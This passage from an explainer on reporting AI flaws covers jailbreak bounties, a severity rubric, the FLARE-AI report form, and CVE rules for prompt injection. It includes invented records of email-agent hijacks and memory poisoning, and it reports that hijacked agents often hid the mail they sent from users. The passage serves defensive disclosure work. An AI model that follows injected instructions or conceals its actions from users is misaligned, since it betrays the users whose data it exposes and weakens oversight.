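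Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise in which finders would keep full prompts and harmful answers private but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. Finders could also notify governments and other affected developers. This seems right for most jailbreaks. Occasionally a general description could give away too much, and the parties could then limit it to the dates and the severity.

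Vendors also lose some reports when they require broad secrecy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote one person with relevant interests who was reluctant to sign an NDA for OpenAI's biological bounty, and note that many jailbreakers post their findings on X instead. These examples don't show how many people stay away. Anthropic could provide better evidence by publishing the number of valid reports from each of its open and closed programmes, although the difference in pay would complicate the comparison.

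Finders outside the closed programmes may get no answer. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the safety address of xAI, now SpaceXAI, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Publishing the jailbreak would have been reckless, but keeping it confidential did nothing to get it fixed, and secrecy protects the public only if the vendor acts on the report.

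### Who decides how serious a jailbreak is

Vendors usually grade the reports they receive, and they have reasons to grade them low. A serious finding may require a larger reward and embarrass a company that has just advertised its safeguards. Anthropic uses an internal rubric for biological jailbreaks, so outsiders can't check whether it graded a report fairly.

Anthropic has proposed a more open system for cyber jailbreaks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It is drafting the framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, according to Quartz (2026). In the draft, Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four questions:

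- how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn the result into a real attack
- how easily an attacker could find the jailbreak

The combined score gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Graders may raise the calculated level if they think it understates the danger, but they may not lower it.

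Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the framework as explicitly modelled on CVSS. But a CJS score depends much more on the date than a CVSS score does. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. The draft assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been serious then. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same output would add nothing to the score.

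The draft also rates a flaw as more severe if it has no quick fix. In the policies that Piao and colleagues studied, some vendors used the lack of a quick fix as a reason to reject a report. The draft's rule is better, because a weakness that will remain for months gives attackers more time and makes it more important to warn users.

A published rubric makes it harder for a vendor to dismiss a finding without explanation, but Anthropic would still grade jailbreaks of its own models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want finders to be able to appeal to an independent expert, and in the longer term they want an outside clearinghouse to do the grading. An appeal would be especially useful under an NDA, since the finder can't publish the evidence for other experts to review.

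None of this helps much with hijacked agents. An injection that makes an agent forward someone's private email gives the attacker no new hacking expertise, so CJS would probably rate it as informational, no matter how much the victim lost. To grade a hijacking, a vendor needs to consider which data and tools the agent can reach, how often the attack works when repeated, and whether the user would notice in time to stop it.

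## FLARE-AI: one report form for many recipients

Someone who reports a hijacked agent may have to give the same details many times because each recipient has its own form. If an attack works on a dozen companies' products, reporting it to all of them could take a day or more, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026). The three and their colleagues built FLARE-AI, a website where people can describe a flaw once and send the same report to several recipients.

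### Twelve forms, from 7 fields to 53

To decide what the form should ask, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems. OpenAI runs two of them, and Anthropic, Google, CERT/CC and the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, run one each. The other six include public databases and a bug bounty platform that accepts reports about any company's AI.

OpenAI's form for reporting security flaws has 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53. Longer forms don't always collect more kinds of information, such as the affected system, the severity or the steps to reproduce the flaw. The researchers counted 11 kinds in OpenAI's 7 fields and 9 in the 19 fields of the AI Incident Database.

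The systems also differ in which reports they accept and how they handle them. Some accept only vulnerabilities, and others only events that have already caused harm. Three of the 12 let finders stay anonymous, nine have a route to publication, and eight have a process for sharing reports with other organisations. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finder has already made the flaw public, although recipients said they need to know this to decide which reports to handle first.

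Between June and August 2025, the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI developers. The rest came from databases, coordination bodies, bounty platforms and other groups, mostly in North America and Europe. The team showed them early versions of the form and asked which questions were missing or unnecessary. Finders wanted a short form, while recipients wanted more detail.

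### How the form works

FLARE-AI has eight steps. It begins with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the flaw involves such material, FLARE-AI stops the ordinary process and directs the finder to the right authorities, because possessing or sending the evidence can itself be illegal. Otherwise, the other two answers determine which of four types of report the finder fills in. For example, the finder would fill in a vulnerability report for a hijack that a tester has tried only on test accounts, but a security incident report if a criminal had already used it to steal someone's mail.

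Next, the finder names the affected system and can leave contact details. After that, the form shows only questions that fit the earlier answers. Someone who selects psychological harm sees a list of specific kinds, such as harassment. The form has up to 30 fields, but only six are required: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. It has separate questions about severity for individuals and for society, because some flaws, such as a chatbot's tendency to flatter, may do little harm to one person but a lot across millions.

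In the last step, the finder downloads the report and chooses who should get it. The report is in JSON-LD, a format in which every item has a label that software can read. If the finder has tagged a particular model, FLARE-AI preselects its developer along with suitable coordinators and databases. It can also convert the report into the formats that some recipients use, including CERT/CC's.

Labeled fields can still contain wrong information, as in Longpre and colleagues' sample report. The system field lists GPT-3.5-Turbo, but according to the description, the finder copied part of two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. The report also lists a research experiment as having already caused real-world harm. The sample is only an illustration, but a program that sorted reports by these fields would send it to the wrong queue, so recipients still need someone to read the description.

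### What FLARE-AI can do so far

Security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found. They found some terms unclear and wanted an "unknown" option, and the team fixed these problems. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads more people to report flaws or whether recipients fix them faster. They count 22 kinds of information in their form, more than in any of the other 12 forms, but they also chose which kinds to count, so the comparison favours FLARE-AI.

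FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it launched on 1 July 2026. Zhu and colleagues wrote that it delivered reports only to "a few organizations" that had agreed to receive them, but they did not name the organizations. One is CERT/CC, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, the online platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate reports with vendors.

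Anthropic, Google and OpenAI advised on FLARE-AI's design, but they don't necessarily accept its reports. Finders should check which recipients FLARE-AI can reach and send the downloaded file to the others themselves. They can look up where to send it on a page that lists 15 reporting systems and what each one accepts. FLARE-AI doesn't prepare submissions for regulators, so companies with a legal duty to report an incident can't rely on it for that.

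### Databases of flaws and incidents

FLARE-AI's list of possible recipients includes public databases, where a report can help people who have no connection to the affected vendor. The main ones collect different things:

| Database | What it collects | When a hijacked agent would belong there |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database (AIID) | Incidents that have appeared in the news | After a hijack has become public |
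| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Failures, vulnerabilities and harms that people submit | Once it is safe to publish, even if nobody was harmed |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' methods against AI systems | When the method could help other defenders |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Real-world incidents and hazards | After harm, or when harm is plausible |
| AIAAIC | Incidents and controversies involving AI and automation | After a hijack has become public |

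AIID also covers potential and near harms, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). But a database built from news reports can't include incidents journalists haven't heard about. Anthropic's January break-in, for example, stayed out of the news until September. The number of entries therefore partly reflects publicity and is a poor guide to how often attackers hijack agents.

### What a report on an agent needs

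Reporters using FLARE-AI are asked for the model and its version, but Longpre and colleagues' list of information has no specific entry for an agent's memory, tools or permissions. A developer who knows only the model can't tell how an email agent was able to send a stolen document.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) lists what investigators need to know after an attack on an agent. Two editors compiled the list from the views of 23 experts, who are also co-authors. The paper does not test the list on real incidents, and it leaves open which items should be mandatory.

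The list includes what the agent read from its memory and what it wrote there. An attacker can plant an instruction in memory that takes effect much later, so the conversation in which the damage happens may look innocent. The EU's AI Act requires some companies to keep logs for at least six months, but an attack that builds up slowly could go unnoticed for longer, and the logs may be gone by then.

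Pustozerova and colleagues want reports to describe both the tools and autonomy that the design allows and what actually happened. For example, an agent may have access to ten tools and use only two, or a product may be able to ask the user before each step, but the user may have turned that off. Investigators also need to know whose account the agent used and who gave it the task, because an agent can pass work to other agents with different permissions.

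Such detailed records create new risks. The list includes the authentication tokens the agent used, and a report that copied one could give every recipient a working credential. It is safer to identify the token without including its value. More generally, Pustozerova and colleagues separate the evidence a company stores from the part it discloses. They also warn that an attacker might cause an incident just to make a company reveal confidential information in its report.

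Attackers may target the reporting process too. A hijacked agent could alter its own logs. If the recipient uses an agent to sort reports, an injection quoted in a report could hijack that agent. This risk applies to FLARE-AI because its reports are meant for software to process. Recipients can reduce the risk by keeping the attack text in a separate file that the sorting agent can't access.

Pustozerova and colleagues suggest protecting privacy by using broad categories instead of free text in standard reports. That works for published statistics, but a vendor needs a written explanation to understand an attack it hasn't seen before.

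### A record of a successful hijack

The maintainers of the Linux kernel expect a security report to name the exact version, explain the impact and include a program that triggers the bug. If that program doesn't work, they seriously question the report, according to Help Net Security's *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (2026). A report on an agent also has to state how often the attack worked.

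The following record describes an invented attack on an email agent. "Public" fields would appear when the finder and vendor publish the flaw, and "restricted" fields would go only to those who need them to fix or test it. In the last column, "forms" marks information from Longpre and colleagues' survey, "agents" marks information from Pustozerova and colleagues' list, and "added" marks suggestions found in neither.

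| Field | Entry | Access | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Vulnerability, found with test accounts; no known harm | Public | Forms |
| Model | Model A, version of 14 September, temperature 1 | Public | Forms |
| Harness | Version 5.1, default settings | Public | Added |
| Tools | Available: mail, calendar, files. Used: mail and files | Public | Agents |
| Permissions and autonomy | Users can require approval for outgoing mail, but this is off by default and was off in the test | Public | Agents |
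| Identity | Agent used the user's own account; no other agents involved | Public | Agents |
| Memory | Agent read one note about writing style and wrote nothing | Restricted | Agents |
| Entry point | Body of an email from an unknown sender | Public | Agents |
| Attack text | Separate encrypted file with a reference number | Restricted | Forms |
| Attempts | 14 successes in 50 attempts (28%; 95% interval 17% to 42%) | Public | Added |
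| How success was judged | A program checked whether a planted document reached the attacker's test mailbox | Public | Added |
| Impact | Attacker could get any email or file the agent can read | Public | Forms |
| Visible to the user? | In 11 of the 14 successes, the agent's reply didn't mention the email it had sent | Public | Added |
| Transfer | 3 successes in 20 attempts on another company's agent; finder told that company the same day | Restricted until it responds | Added |
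| Fix | Harness 5.2 asks for approval before the agent writes to a new address | Public | Forms |
| Retest | Original attack: 0 of 50. Revised attack: 4 of 50, using an address the user had written to before | Counts public; method restricted | Added |
| Publication date | 30 days after the fix | Public | Forms |

FLARE-AI has an optional field for "statistical validation metrics", which could hold the number of attempts and successes, but Longpre and colleagues don't define it further. The division into public and restricted fields is also a suggestion, based on their plan to give databases only public information and developers the full technical details.

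The retest needs both results, because a revised attack still works 8% of the time. The second company could also see from the record that the attack depends on a permission its own product may grant by default.

### A record of a failed attack

The second record describes another invented attack on the same agent, in which the tester tried to plant a lasting instruction in the agent's memory. This record uses the same labels for access as the first.

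| Field | Entry | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Model and harness | Model A, version of 14 September, temperature 1; harness 5.2 | Public |
| Permissions | Agent may save notes, but the harness blocks a note if the request came from outside content | Public |
| Attacker's goal | Make the agent copy future emails to an outsider | Public |
| Entry point | Description in a calendar invitation | Public |
| Attack text | Separate encrypted file | Restricted |
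| Attacker's effort | 30 revisions by a person who could see the agent's replies | Public |
| Attempts | 0 successes in 60 attempts with the final text; true rate could be up to 4.9% | Public |
| How success was judged | A program compared the agent's memory before and after | Public |
| Furthest point reached | Model tried to save the instruction in 9 attempts; harness blocked all 9 | Restricted until the model's developer responds |
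| Ability check | Agent saved a harmless note in 10 of 10 attempts when the user asked | Public |
| Impact | None in the test | Public |
| Transfer | Not tested on other agents | Public |
| Fix and retest | Harness needs no fix; repeat the test when the model or the memory rules change | Public |

The harness stopped the attack, so a bug bounty would probably close this report without payment. But the model still followed the attacker in nine attempts. The attack might work if another company used the same model in a harness that doesn't check the source of a note, so the model's developer should get the report too.

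A finder could submit the nine attempts through FLARE-AI as a flaw in the model. If the model had ignored the attack every time, the record wouldn't fit, because the form is for reporting flaws. Records of failed attacks fit better in test suites, where other testers can use them to avoid repeating work or to check whether a later version has become less secure.

### A clearinghouse for AI flaws

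FLARE-AI can deliver a report, but it can't rate a flaw's severity or coordinate a publication date among competing companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would do both. It would accept reports all year, grade them by a common standard, and warn every affected laboratory and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, finders could publish their work and receive a bounty funded by the laboratories. The clearinghouse would also publish how often people find jailbreaks in each model and how long the fixes take.

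The clearinghouse was designed for jailbreaks, but a hijack that works on several companies' agents raises the same problem. For either kind of flaw, vendors would have to change any non-disclosure terms that stop finders from reporting to the clearinghouse.

Their model is CERT/CC, which already does part of this work for AI. When a FLARE-AI report arrives through VINCE, CERT/CC and an AI security team at the same institute review it and, if warranted, contact the affected companies. They can also assign CVE identifiers and publish notices, so users may hear about a flaw even if they don't follow AI research. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) called for a central organisation of this kind more than a year before FLARE-AI launched.

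Handling the reports could take a lot of work. In Knight (2026), *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the AI testing company Humane Intelligence, warns of a flood of reports, many of them minor. Many would also be duplicates. The Linux kernel's security team has found that several people often report the same AI-discovered bug on the same day. Duplicate prompt injections are harder to spot because the wording can differ. Checking them is also laborious, since repeating one attack 50 times on each of 12 agents means 600 runs before anyone tests a fix. The clearinghouse could limit the load by copying a kernel rule that asks new reporters to send one report and wait for confirmation before sending more.

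CERT/CC may also get more reports from elsewhere. In 2026, the US government set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws that AI systems find in ordinary software. It also publishes its findings through VINCE, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts think the government has promised too much, although Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. If both streams of reports grow, flaws in agents could have to wait behind many ordinary bugs.

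Finders may doubt that a clearinghouse will fairly grade flaws in a laboratory's systems if the laboratories pay for the bounties. Laboratories may fear that a record of these flaws will help someone sue them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this fear already gives companies a reason not to answer reports.

Confidentiality could make companies more willing to take part. In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group, proposed SAFE, a confidential channel for incidents and near misses involving agents (SiliconANGLE, *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120*, 2026). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* cites NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation as a precedent. But Nvidia, Cisco and other companies that sell AI or security products led the drafting, so outsiders may doubt SAFE's independence too.

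A public agency could be more independent. The *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a bill introduced in June, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology set up a voluntary reporting programme. Knight writes that the institute would also keep a central database. But a voluntary programme can't make a laboratory respond. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that European aviation law combines a duty to report with the removal of names and protection from punishment. Companies can therefore be required to report and still have some assurance about the consequences.

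The most serious objection to a clearinghouse is that it would hold many unfixed flaws in one place. Longpre and colleagues warn that such a collection would attract attackers, and by default FLARE-AI keeps no copy of a report. A clearinghouse can't avoid the risk as easily, because it needs the attacks to grade them and test the fixes. It could store only the record and leave the encrypted attack text with the finder, who would release it for each test.

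Sending an attack directly to 12 vendors also creates 12 copies of it. A clearinghouse could hold the only complete copy and give each vendor just what it needs to protect its own product. If a flaw affects only one product, a clearinghouse would add another copy and do little that the vendor couldn't, so the finder should normally report the flaw only to the vendor.

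## Identifiers and embargoes: the CVE Program and the Langflow vulnerability

A vendor that accepts a report about its agent still has to decide whether to assign the flaw a CVE identifier. The flaws Guan exploited in three coding agents received none. Vendors sometimes decline to assign identifiers to agent flaws because no complete fix exists or because the attack works only some of the time. The CVE Program's rules give little support for either reason.

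### When an agent flaw gets an identifier

Version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's rules for CNAs took effect on 25 August 2026. The first half of its definition of a vulnerability covers weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second half covers conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". An agent that emails a user's files to a stranger violates an implicit policy, even if every component works as its developer intended.

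A CNA should assign an identifier when it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability in a product it covers and the flaw is public or soon will be. It should also make the flaw public if people other than the vendor need to act on it. A CNA can't base a decision only on the type of technology, so it can't refuse an identifier merely because the flaw involves AI.

Most of these rules are recommendations, though, and the vendor usually decides first. If the vendor sees no vulnerability, the finder has to go through a dispute process while the flaw is private, but once it is public, a supervising body has to make its own decision. This gives a finder who wants an identifier for a disputed injection a reason to publish early, which works against coordinated disclosure.

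Version 4.2.0 adds one protection for finders. A CNA must offer a way to request an identifier without accepting terms that restrict assigning or publishing it, or the CNA loses its right to decide first. This could affect a vendor whose only reporting channel is a bounty programme with a confidentiality agreement.

### Whether the flaw is in the model or the application

The CVE Program has an AI Working Group that helps CNAs interpret the rules for AI products. The group surveyed its members on which AI flaws should get identifiers, and in January the Board noted "surprisingly mixed results" (CVE Board, 2025). By October, the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release AI products, covering prompt injection and flaws in how software loads model files. According to the Board's minutes, the group emphasised that most issues arise in the applications that use models (CVE Board,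 2025). Board members wanted the playbook to distinguish more precisely between vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploits.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the same argument in more detail. It compares attacks on models to SQL injection, where the database runs the query it receives and the fault lies with the application that let a stranger shape the query. A model likewise processes whatever text it receives, while the application controls who can supply text and what happens to the output. NVIDIA also asks whether an identifier would help users of one model fix something, or would only repeat that all models are open to this kind of attack. It makes one exception, for a model that an attacker has corrupted through its training data, because users can identify the affected file.

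NVIDIA is right that most fixes are in the application rather than the model. The developer of an email agent can require approval for outgoing messages without waiting for a new model. But models differ more than NVIDIA suggests. In Louck's payment tests, the same attack always worked on two models and never on a third. A company using either of the first two could act on a notice that named the model and its version. NVIDIA also leaves out the half of the definition about security policies, and it publishes models itself, so it has an interest in keeping them out of the catalogue.

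### Why CWE-1427 fits direct injection better

CVE records usually also name a type of weakness. The type for prompt injection is CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. It describes a product that builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish the user's input from the developer's instructions.

This fits direct injection, where a user types something that overrides the developer's instructions. It fits indirect injection less well because the user is the victim. The entry mentions outside sources, but according to its guidance, a different weakness may be the root cause when a product builds prompts from third-party material it should not have trusted.

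Two records from November 2026 show the difference. Logged-in users of OpsTree REMS, a monitoring product, could get its chat assistant to reveal hidden instructions, a flaw that CWE-1427 describes well. DeepSeek-Reasonix, a coding agent, could accept hostile instructions from a file in the project it was working on. Its record lists both CWE-1427 and CWE-349, which covers accepting untrusted data together with trusted data. CWE-349 gives a developer a better idea of what to fix, because the agent needs to treat a stranger's file differently from its user's instructions.

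CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, reproduces the entry for CWE-1427 and had linked it to 29 vulnerabilities by mid-November. That number undercounts the flaws that attackers could exploit through prompt injection, because some, including those that Meged found in Claude Code and Gemini CLI, have other labels.

### A missing permission check

Suppose a user has told an agent to ask before running commands, but the harness lets one tool run them without asking. This violates an explicit policy, and the vendor can fix it with a specific change, so the flaw should get an identifier under the CVE Program's rules. If the agent exists only as a hosted service, the CVE record must include a tag for hosted services, so readers know they have no software to update.

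The decision is harder if the check exists but is off by default. A CNA should treat a default setting as a vulnerability if its effect on security is surprising or poorly documented, but may decline to do so if the setting is well documented and widely known. If users turn off the check themselves and the consequences are well documented, this is normally not a vulnerability.

The rules also give AWS some support in its dispute over Strands, the toolkit that can run a tool call from an agent's message history without calling the model. If a product is vulnerable because of how it uses another product's functionality, and that functionality can be used securely, each vulnerable product gets its own identifier. AWS documents a secure way to use Strands, so on this reading the identifiers would go to the applications that copy strangers' messages into an agent's history. But nobody has a list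 of those applications, so most of their users would never get a warning.

The same rule applies to the three flaws that Louck traced to the specification of Google's payment protocol. If companies have no secure way to follow the specification, one identifier covers all the products that use it. Otherwise, each vulnerable product needs its own.

### An injection that works 5% of the time

Suppose a hostile email makes an agent forward private messages in 5% of attempts. The rules set no minimum success rate, and an attacker can keep sending emails until one works. The flaw could therefore qualify for an identifier even though its success rate is far below the 50% that OpenAI requires for a bounty.

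The finder does have to supply reasonable evidence, which here means the number of attempts and successes and, ideally, the transcripts.

A vendor's best objection is the rule that getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique does not normally count as a vulnerability. The vendor could argue that its injection filter and its model's safety training are such techniques. But in ordinary software, a mitigation makes an existing flaw harder to exploit, and the flaw itself can still get an identifier. By the same reasoning, the flaw that lets a stranger make the agent forward private mail should get an identifier, though a new wording that gets past the filter should not.

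This reading also keeps the number of identifiers manageable. CNAs count problems as separate vulnerabilities if a vendor can fix each one independently. A thousand hostile emails therefore count as one vulnerability if a single approval step would stop them all. A CNA that is unsure whether two problems need separate fixes should assign one identifier. If a fix is incomplete, the CNA may keep the old identifier or assign a new one for the remaining flaw. A new one would usually be clearer, because scanners may already treat the old one as fixed.

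CNAs have assigned identifiers to prompt injections before. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes CVE-2024-3303, published in February 2025, a flaw in GitLab's development platform that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. GitLab corrected it in three releases, so the record looks much like one for any other software flaw.

### A model that follows hostile text without tools

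In the third example, a user pastes a web page into a chatbot, and text hidden in the page makes the model answer in rhyme. The attacker gains no access and nobody loses any data. Because the behavior has no security impact, a CNA should not call it a vulnerability.

The absence of tools doesn't settle every case, though. The REMS assistant revealed its hidden instructions just by answering a message, and a CNA gave that flaw an identifier with a medium severity score of 5.3. Hidden text could also make a chatbot misreport the account number on an invoice, which could lead the user to pay the attacker. One CNA might consider this a violation of integrity, and another an unreliable answer that the user should have checked. Under the rules, a CNA that can't reach a clear decision should assign an identifier, so that people have a common name for the problem.

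If another company connects the same model to a mail tool, the hostile text could do damage there. That company's agent would then have the vulnerability, even though the chatbot did not.

### What CNAs said about their workload

CNAs have to make these judgements while handling a rapidly growing number of reports, mostly about flaws that AI models have found in ordinary software. By April 2026, an average of 174 CVE records were appearing each day, up from 132 in 2025, according to the researcher Jerry Gamblin in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026) reports that GitHub alone had published more than 7,000 identifiers by early August.

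On 30 July, the CVE Program (2026) held an online forum on AI-enabled discovery, for which more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. Some participants described a tenfold or greater increase in reports. Their biggest problem was checking which reports were real and new. Obviously nonsensical reports had become rarer, but professional-looking ones could still be wrong and took longer to dismiss. Many participants mentioned backlogs and burnout.

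Others said AI had helped them, for instance to draft CVE records and reproduce flaws, and a minority had noticed no meaningful change. Researchers were generally more positive about automation than open-source maintainers, who tended to say it had done little to reduce their manual work. The organisers treated the survey as a trial run. People with too many reports may also have been more likely to attend, so the answers don't show how common these problems are.

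The forum produced no new policy, but speakers proposed shorter reports that include a working demonstration and, where possible, a patch. They also wanted companies that depend on open-source projects to contribute money and staff. Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, presented a tool that checks whether the files and functions mentioned in a report exist before a maintainer has to read it. The tool could filter out some false reports about harnesses. It would help less with prompt injection, where someone has to run the attack repeatedly to find out how often it works.

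Participants disagreed about how serious the situation is. Gamblin argued that the catalogue exists to name flaws, and that its growth partly reflects better reporting. At DEF CON about a week later, Katie Noble of Intel, who sits on the CVE Program's board, said she did not think the program could keep up, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### AI companies as numbering authorities

The program has also given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary CNA status, so they can assign identifiers to flaws their models find in certain software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets the terms. The pilot runs for six months and ends with a formal review. A person must validate each finding, and the company must provide reproducible evidence and, when feasible, a proposed fix. The company must not assign an identifier to a flaw that could be exposed only in an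 unsupported installation or one with little real-world relevance.

Under the pilot, the companies can't override vendors that are CNAs themselves. If Claude finds a missing permission check in Google's agent toolkit, Google still decides on the identifier. If Claude finds one in the harness of a start-up that isn't a CNA, Anthropic has to contact the start-up and let it choose a CNA. If no other CNA has assigned an identifier and published the record after 72 hours, Anthropic may do so.

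On its own, that rule could expose a small developer's users three days after the first email. But the pilot also requires coordinated disclosure for medium and high severity flaws and tells companies to minimise avoidable exposure before a fix. The 72 hours therefore probably determine who may assign the number, while the embargo can last longer. The CVE Program should state this, because a small developer may not know which rule takes priority.

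Assigning CVE numbers faster won't fix the flaws. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes Anthropic's count of 1,596 disclosed vulnerabilities in open-source software as of 22 May. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, who had patched 629 of them, or about 12%. Some of the rest may be false positives and others may be recent, so the figure doesn't measure neglect. But more than 4,400 reports have no recorded patch, and any real flaws among them are dangerous if an attacker also finds them.

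### Langflow and the first 20 hours

An embargo protects users only until publication, and attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow less than a day after it was published. Langflow is an open-source tool for building AI pipelines, which connect models to data and other software. The flaw, CVE-2026-33017, let attackers run code on a Langflow server with a single web request, without logging in. It was an ordinary software flaw and did not involve prompt injection.

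Attackers were exploiting the Langflow vulnerability within 20 hours of the advisory, according to *Policy Pulse*, which cites the security company Sysdig. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities and set a remediation deadline of 8 April 2026. It had added an earlier Langflow flaw to the catalogue in May 2025.

*Policy Pulse* does not give dates for the private report, the fix or the advisory, so readers can't tell how long the embargo lasted or whether users could already update when the attacks began. The 20 hours are counted from when the flaw became public. If nobody had attacked it earlier, secrecy had protected users until then.

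Few users can respond that quickly. Someone who checks for security notices once a week has about a 12% chance (20 hours out of 168) of checking before the attacks begin. Project Zero's 30-day delay after a patch helps less when the attack is a single request that a skilled reader may be able to work out from the changed code.

A vendor with a flaw like this could announce a day or two in advance that a critical update is coming, without saying which part of the product it affects. Administrators could then have someone ready to install it. Those who can't update at once could take the server off the public internet.

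### Whether to treat a flaw as already known

Some maintainers doubt that embargoes are still worth the effort. On 28 April 2026, Jeremy Stanley wrote on oss-security, a mailing list for open-source security, that he was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily find any flaw found with a language model. If he did, he would stop handling such flaws under embargo. He cited the number of reports and the risk that someone would publish early. Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, replied that maintainers of the Linux kernel and several internet name servers seemed to agree.

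ROI AI (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, called it absurd to make the reports public. It argued that publication helps attackers and puts pressure on maintainers, who can work at their own pace when reports are private. It had also seen little evidence of duplicates, having sent a dozen or so reports to one major project without anyone calling any of them a duplicate. It thought maintainers could use any duplicates to decide what to fix first. ROI AI posted from a sales address, so it may have a commercial interest in how maintainers treat such reports.

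A dozen reports to one project are weak evidence that duplicate reports are rare. Both the Linux kernel's security team and participants in the CVE forum have reported receiving duplicates. Attackers with similar models can presumably find some of the same flaws. However, a model may find different flaws each time it examines the same code, so a duplicate report of one flaw doesn't mean that every flaw is easy to find again.

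The value of an embargo depends on how quickly attackers find the flaw independently. Suppose they have the same chance of finding it each day. These are invented rates:

| Chance of discovery each day | Flaw still unknown to attackers after 14 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 91% |
| 1% | 87% | 40% |
| 5% | 49% | 1% |

At 1% a day, a 90-day embargo would usually fail, but a 14-day embargo would usually hold. Publishing immediately would reveal the flaw to every attacker. Stanley's concern is therefore a good argument for shorter embargoes, but a weak one for abandoning them while users have no fix. Immediate publication makes more sense if attackers are already using the flaw, or if users can protect themselves without an update.

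Some agent flaws are probably much easier to rediscover than others. A model can find a missing permission check by reading a harness's public code, so Stanley's assumption may often be right for flaws like this. The strongest prompt injections seem harder to find, since very few attempts in Gray Swan's competition succeeded against the most robust model. An embargo on one of those attacks may hold for longer, although better automated attack tools would shorten that time.

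An embargo also makes it hard to prove later who knew about a flaw and when. Anthropic addresses this by publishing a hash for each finding it has reported or plans to report. When it publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the hash. A test author could do the same with a prompt injection to prove that the text existed on a certain date without revealing it.

### What the EU requires when attackers exploit a flaw

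Makers of agent software now also have legal deadlines in the European Union. Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for software and connected devices, were due to begin on 11 September 2026, according to *Policy Pulse*. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties apply when a maker has reliable evidence that someone has maliciously exploited a vulnerability in its product, so a researcher's demonstration on test accounts doesn't trigger them.

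The maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available. These reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The maker must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. A separate duty covers severe security incidents.

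The Act covers software that companies supply commercially in the EU, along with the remote services that software needs to work. It would normally cover a coding agent that users install, but may not cover one that exists only as a website. Open-source projects without commercial activity are largely exempt.

The Act makes no exception for attacks that work only some of the time, so one successful hijack by a criminal could be enough. It also doesn't let a maker wait for a complete fix before warning users. If a maker responds to a hijack by requiring approval for outgoing mail, that starts the 14-day deadline for the final report, even if the model can still follow hostile instructions.

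But the first deadline starts only when the maker learns of the attack. An agent can hide a harmful action from its user, as many did in Gray Swan's competition. A maker that keeps few logs, or never examines them, may therefore never learn of an attack to report.
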